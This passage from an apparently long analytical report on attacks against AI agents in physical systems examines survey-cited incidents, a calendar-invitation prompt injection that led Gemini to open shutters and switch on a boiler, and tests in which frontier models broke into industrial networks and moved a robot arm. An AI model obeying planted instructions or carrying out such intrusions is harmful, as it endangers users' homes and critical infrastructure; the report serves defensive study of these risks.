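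This advice fits the test results, but it isn't additional evidence that the defences work. It also creates a practical problem for operators, because rigorous monitoring produces alarms that tire them. At ANCHOR-Grid's higher false-alarm rate, a plant running one check a second would interrupt its operators about every 67 seconds.

### Whether detection can decide

Hatami and colleagues conclude that detectors should not make the final decision in safety-critical systems. They want designers to rely on provenance, which is evidence of where data came from, and on physical signals that are hard to forge. Much of the evidence supports their conclusion about detectors. A relay must act too quickly to wait for a slow detector, a residual alarm can't detect a changed goal, and the guardrail that prevented the most harm in Wang and colleagues' test also blocked nearly all the useful work.

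The second half is less convincing, because ANCHOR-Grid is a detector. It compares a signal with a reference and, like other detectors, misses some forgeries and raises false alarms. Its physical basis may make it harder to fool, but the grid operator still has to decide what to do when the alarm goes off. AuthGuard-R is a better example of a defence that doesn't depend on detection, since it gives signs no authority over the destination, without checking whether they are malicious.

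The consequences of a detector's errors matter more. In the warehouse, a designer could keep the speed filter and a fixed top speed on at all times, let only signed jobs set destinations, and let detectors slow the robot but never raise a limit. A false alarm would then delay the robot by a few seconds, and if a detector missed an attack, the other limits would still apply. Spoofed distances could still defeat the filter, but the robot would hit someone at no more than the fixed top speed.

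A detector can reasonably be allowed to block actions without human review where missed attacks and false alarms would both do little harm. Llama Guard's check of the request took under a second and wrongly blocked about 3 per cent of safe household tasks. If it stops a robot from fetching a towel, the owner can ask again. Disconnecting a healthy power station by mistake would usually do far more harm, so a grid operator would want much stronger evidence than a single alarm.

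## What has been observed in deployed systems

Reports of real attacks need checking because surveys and news stories use the word "incident" for at least four different things: an attack that does harm through an embedded agent in use, a researcher's demonstration on a product that people own, an ordinary security flaw in a machine that contains AI, and an attack in which the AI belongs to the attacker. Only the first is direct evidence that criminals or saboteurs exploit the weaknesses found in laboratories.

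### Tracing the reported incidents

Hatami and colleagues describe several real-world incidents in their survey. The best documented is the theft of about $25 million from the British engineering company Arup. In early 2024, an Arup employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and made the payments they asked for.

The criminals used AI to deceive a person who had permission to make payments. The survey classes this as an attack on the user-agent surface, but no AI agent handled the request and no machine moved. The case still supports the concern about forged calls to the cold store's night operator.

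Hatami and colleagues write that somebody used cloned voices to impersonate operators in vehicle control centres, and that the false commands altered traffic management and caused safety hazards. This would be a serious attack if it happened, but they give no city, date or operator. Their source is *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Sadaf, Iqbal and colleagues, 2023), a general overview of the technology and its security problems. An overview can mention a real case, but it would be a second-hand source for an event that should have led to an official inquiry. The claim is unconfirmed and shouldn't count as an incident until someone can name the control centre.

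The survey's other claim is that attackers hijacked companies' AI assistants, showing how weak trust boundaries can allow unauthorised control of machinery such as factory robot arms. The wording could suggest that someone took over an arm, though it doesn't quite say so. The survey cites an earlier one by Owoputi and Ray, published in November 2022, twelve days before the release of ChatGPT. Owoputi and Ray's section on attacks classifies methods such as forged messages and denial of service, but reports no hijacked assistant or factory arm. The closest case it describes is an experiment in which attackers intercepted messages and disrupted a group of robots moving in formation.

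A third case seems to be real but is reported in the wrong setting. Hatami and colleagues describe a malicious MCP server that secretly copied emails to an attacker. They place the theft "in industrial environments", though nothing in their description involves physical machinery. They cite a 2024 review of industrial control systems by Aslam and colleagues, but elsewhere they list the same kind of theft among disclosures from 2025, which that review can't have covered.

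The remaining claims have similar problems. The survey supports its claim that forged video hid intrusions in smart grids by citing a 2019 method for detecting false video frames, by Nagothu and colleagues, and a 2024 survey of threats to smart grids. It cites two reviews for its claim that false sensor readings led medical devices to make mistakes. It also lists the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues as an incident, although the experiment took place on a virtual machine. The two forgeries it mentions that reached a wide audience, a fake video of Ukraine's president and a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, misled people and briefly moved financial markets.

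As cited, none of these cases documents an attacker causing physical harm through an embedded agent. Such cases may exist in company files, court records or local news, and a poorly cited event may still have happened.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

A much cruder attack is easier to confirm. In the summer of 2023, in protests that NPR covered that August, people in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped and stayed put until somebody removed the cone.

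The cars were embedded agents in commercial use, and the protesters caused a denial of service without a password, a laser or any knowledge of the software. Nothing suggests that the sensors failed, since there really was a cone on the car. Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexpected object in front of the windscreen, but a human driver would then have got out and removed it.

The protesters therefore exploited a cautious rule, as attackers do with phantom obstacles. The harm was mostly blocked traffic, though a stationary car can also delay an ambulance. The tactic's novelty is debatable, because protesters could always stop ordinary cars by standing in front of them. However, one person can stop a driverless car with a cone, leave it there, and go on to the next car.

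### A calendar invitation that operated a home

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can read a user's calendar and operate lights, heating and window shutters through Google's smart-home software. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), the security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair exploited this combination by sending a calendar invitation containing instructions for Gemini to a test user in a flat in Tel Aviv. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation. It later turned off lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler, although the user had asked for none of this.

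This attack was an indirect prompt injection with a physical result, on products that people already had at home. It is stronger evidence than a test in a simulated kitchen because the calendar, the assistant and the boiler were all real. Each part also worked as designed. The calendar accepted a stranger's invitation, as calendars usually do, and the smart-home software carried out commands from the user's own assistant. Gemini was a confused deputy, like the agent in the cold store.

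The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address and could have been in another country, so this attack is easier to repeat than one that uses a printed sign. It worked only if the victim owned devices that Gemini could operate and asked Gemini about the calendar. Gemini acted only after the victim had sent another ordinary message, which helped the attack get past its safeguards.

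The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, about six months before they published their results. Google added ways to detect planted instructions and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. It said no malicious attacker had used the weaknesses.

Asking users to confirm actions works better in a home than in a warehouse. A household opens its shutters only a few times a day, so a request to confirm opening them would seem odd if nobody had mentioned them. Google could also change the assistant on its own servers, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to recall its cars. But the fix can't make the model strictly separate instructions from information, so an attack that uses different wording or a different source of text might still work.

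The researchers ran the demonstration in a home where they had arranged the devices. It shows that the whole attack can work, from the invitation to the boiler, but not how often it would work on strangers. The damage also depends on which devices the owner has connected. Opening the shutters at night could help a burglar, but unlocking a connected door would help more.

### A Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots

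In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in Unitree's Go2, the robot dog that Robey and colleagues had jailbroken. The flaw also affected the larger B2 and two humanoid robots, the G1 and H1. Owners use Bluetooth to connect these robots to a wireless network. Unitree had protected that connection with secret keys that were the same in every robot, and the software didn't properly check what it received. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could take complete control of a robot without conversing with it.

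According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, an infected robot could also infect others nearby without the attacker's help, but the researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. They said Unitree had stopped replying before they went public. Afterwards, the company said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

The attack exploited a classic cyber flaw, like the one in the Jeep's entertainment system. It did not deceive any model, and it would work equally well on a Go2 without a language model. The remedies, giving each robot its own key and checking all incoming data, are decades old.

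If a plan checker such as RoboGuard runs on the robot's own computer, an attacker with complete control of that computer can switch the checker off or change its rules. A speed governor that runs separately from the computer would keep working. An operator who spends the whole security budget on preventing jailbreaks could therefore still lose control of the robot to a nearby attacker with a phone.

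Connected cars have a longer history of such problems. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (2025) mentions more than 126 reported cyber incidents and says that attackers have particularly targeted sensors, GPS and control units. This total is a poor measure of attacks on AI, because an attacker can break into a control unit whether or not a neural network is driving the car. A more informative figure would be the number of cases in which a correct message or image led a model to make a dangerous decision.

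### AI as the attacker's tool

In October 2026, the US consulting company Booz Allen published tests in which leading AI models attacked industrial equipment on an isolated network in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the network as a stand-in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm.

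The testers told the models which ranges of network addresses to examine and gave them no engineering documents or program code. The models mapped the network, looked for known weaknesses, wrote attack software and moved towards the systems that run production. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. The models were not fully autonomous, because the rules required a person to approve any physical action.

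The models also recovered from mistakes. One changed the wrong copy of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had happened, and found the right one. It then discovered that a single gateway already had open connections to 14 industrial devices. It recognised that an attacker could send those devices real commands while showing the operators false displays, as Stuxnet did.

Conventional defences had some effect. A controller at first refused a stop command, and in one run an equipment setting prevented the motor from being started remotely. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, but the models often found another way in. Security software flagged some unusual activity. In a real plant, those warnings might have led someone to investigate, but 16 minutes is little time to understand an alarm and disconnect a network.

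According to Pogorelec, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication, as a skilled engineer could have done. However, a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days. The robot arm was the target; it obeyed commands from an administrator's account, and nobody had to mislead a model controlling it. The tests are strong evidence that AI speeds up some classic attacks, but they provide no evidence about whether an embedded agent would obey a sign or a poisoned tool description.

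Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems and over 200 qualified specialists. Its earlier report on AI as an attacker, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI agents in offence and defence. The company also chose the objectives, built the network and decided what to publish, though none of this makes the results wrong. Eight successes is a small sample. If the models had a 69 per cent chance of meeting each objective, they would still meet all eight about 5 per cent of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

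A smaller experiment shows more of the difficulties. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that researchers at Forescout had used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller made by the German company WAGO to another WAGO model. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller permanently disabled. Forescout, too, sells security products for such equipment.

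That ending would be a failure for a spy who wanted to control the device quietly, but it might satisfy a saboteur. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), published the same day, probably describes the same work but emphasizes that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries. Both descriptions can be true, since an attack that takes hours and sometimes goes wrong can still be much cheaper than hiring an expert.

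Cheaper attacks can change who becomes a target, even if no new weakness exists. Suppose an extortionist expects to make $2,000 on average from attacking a small water utility. The attack isn't worth doing if it needs $20,000 of specialist labour, but it is if a model can do most of the work for $500. The utility's passwords and controllers haven't changed, but its old estimate of the risk is now too low. The same goes for a warehouse that relied on its robots being too obscure to attack.

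In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations. Pogorelec writes that the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks, and that the AI identified a management page at a water organisation as a possible route to the control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems. It also found that the AI produced no new method of attack but reduced the time and skill needed to plan one.

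In August, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), the attackers used AI to generate programs for breaking in and for what they did afterwards. The agencies named water, energy, manufacturing and food among the sectors at risk. The warning is better evidence of a real threat than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show how many plants, if any, were damaged.

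Cyberattacks are causing physical damage. Pogorelec reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. These attacks should not be counted as harm through embedded agents merely because they happened in the same year as the Booz Allen tests. An attacker can flood a pumping station through an ordinary controller, with or without help from AI.

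Security companies generally expect the trend to continue. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes industry experts who say that AI makes specialised industrial systems much easier to attack but also gives defenders new abilities. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) includes a warning that operators "are running out of time". That warning may be right about default passwords, but it has little bearing on whether an operator should let a language model plan a robot's work.

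An attack can also belong to both groups. In RoboPAIR, for example, the attacker uses AI as a tool and targets an embedded agent. An investigator would have to record both facts, because a more cautious planner might stop such an attack, while better passwords would do little to prevent it.

### How much a thin record can prove

The only confirmed harm through embedded agents described here is some blocked streets. This could be because attacks are rare, because there are few agents to attack, or because nobody notices or reports the attacks.

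The number of AI agents in cyber-physical systems is hard to estimate. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many take instructions from a language model or a vision-language-action model. Many industrial arms repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance, so a misleading sign would not affect them. The number of people who use an AI assistant doesn't help either, because most of them may never have connected it to physical equipment such as a boiler.

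Without the number of agents, an absence of reports has no clear meaning. Suppose N robots work for a year, each has a probability p of suffering an attack, and a share q of attacks becomes public. The chance of hearing of no attacks at all is

(1 − pq)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pqN)

This falls to 5 per cent when pqN is about 3. A year without reports therefore rules out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only attack rates above

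p ≈ 3 / (qN)

The table shows that limit for different numbers of robots.

| Robots in use for a year | Every attack becomes public | One in 10 does | One in 100 does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If a fleet has 1,000 robots and one attack in 100 becomes public, a year with no reported attacks is compatible with attacks on almost a third of the fleet. The same result would be strong evidence that attacks are rare if the fleet had 100,000 robots and every attack were reported. The formula assumes that attacks are independent, but they often aren't, because one person with a sign that works on a particular model may use it many times.

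Poor logging can make q very small. Suppose the delivery robot follows the sign at the gate and a thief takes the parcel. The usual records might contain a valid order, a planned route, normal motor readings and a delivery to the side entrance. The company would probably blame the customer's directions or an ordinary navigation error. To find the real cause, an investigator needs the image the planner received, the model version and the plan it produced.

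Storing every image from a camera that records ten a second, at 100 kilobytes each, takes about 86 gigabytes a day per robot, or 8.6 terabytes for a fleet of 100. Storing only the images that the planner uses would take less than a gigabyte a day per robot, if it makes a new plan every ten seconds and uses one image for each. That would preserve the sign at the gate, but it could miss a phantom that someone projected for half a second.

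A company that finds an attack may not disclose it, because publicity could frighten customers, help other attackers or lead to a lawsuit, or because the company may have promised its supplier confidentiality. Researchers, by contrast, gain from publishing their own successful attacks. The public record is therefore likely to contain many demonstrations and few real attacks, however many real attacks occur. Weak citations can inflate the count of real attacks, because surveys can repeat an unconfirmed event from earlier surveys until it looks well established.

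SANS, a security training organisation, summarises Dragos's review of industrial attacks in 2025 with the warning that "the absence of immediate disruption is no longer a sign of safety". Attackers may spend months learning how a plant works before disrupting it. A backdoored model could also operate without causing disruption at first. But if both disruption and its absence counted as evidence of danger, no observation could be reassuring. Signs of preparation, such as an intruder on the network or a model file that doesn't match the original, are better evidence of danger than a lack of disruption.

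Attackers may also have had little reason to target the agents themselves, because easier methods are available. A thief can send a forged invoice, and a saboteur can look for default passwords. Attacks on agents could become more attractive if operators close those routes or if robots start to handle more valuable goods. A year with few attacks on simple robots in fenced warehouses is therefore weak evidence of how often more capable robots on public pavements would be attacked.

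When someone suspects an attack, an operator with good records can test the suspicion. An engineer can show the saved image to the same version of the model 50 times, then remove the sign from the image and repeat the test. If the robot's plan changes to the side entrance in 40 of the 50 runs with the sign and one of the 50 without it, the sign almost certainly caused the wrong delivery. The test cannot show whether someone put the sign there to deceive the robot, which is a question for the police. The test is impossible once the supplier withdraws that version of the model, so the operator needs to run it soon or have an agreement that keeps the version available.
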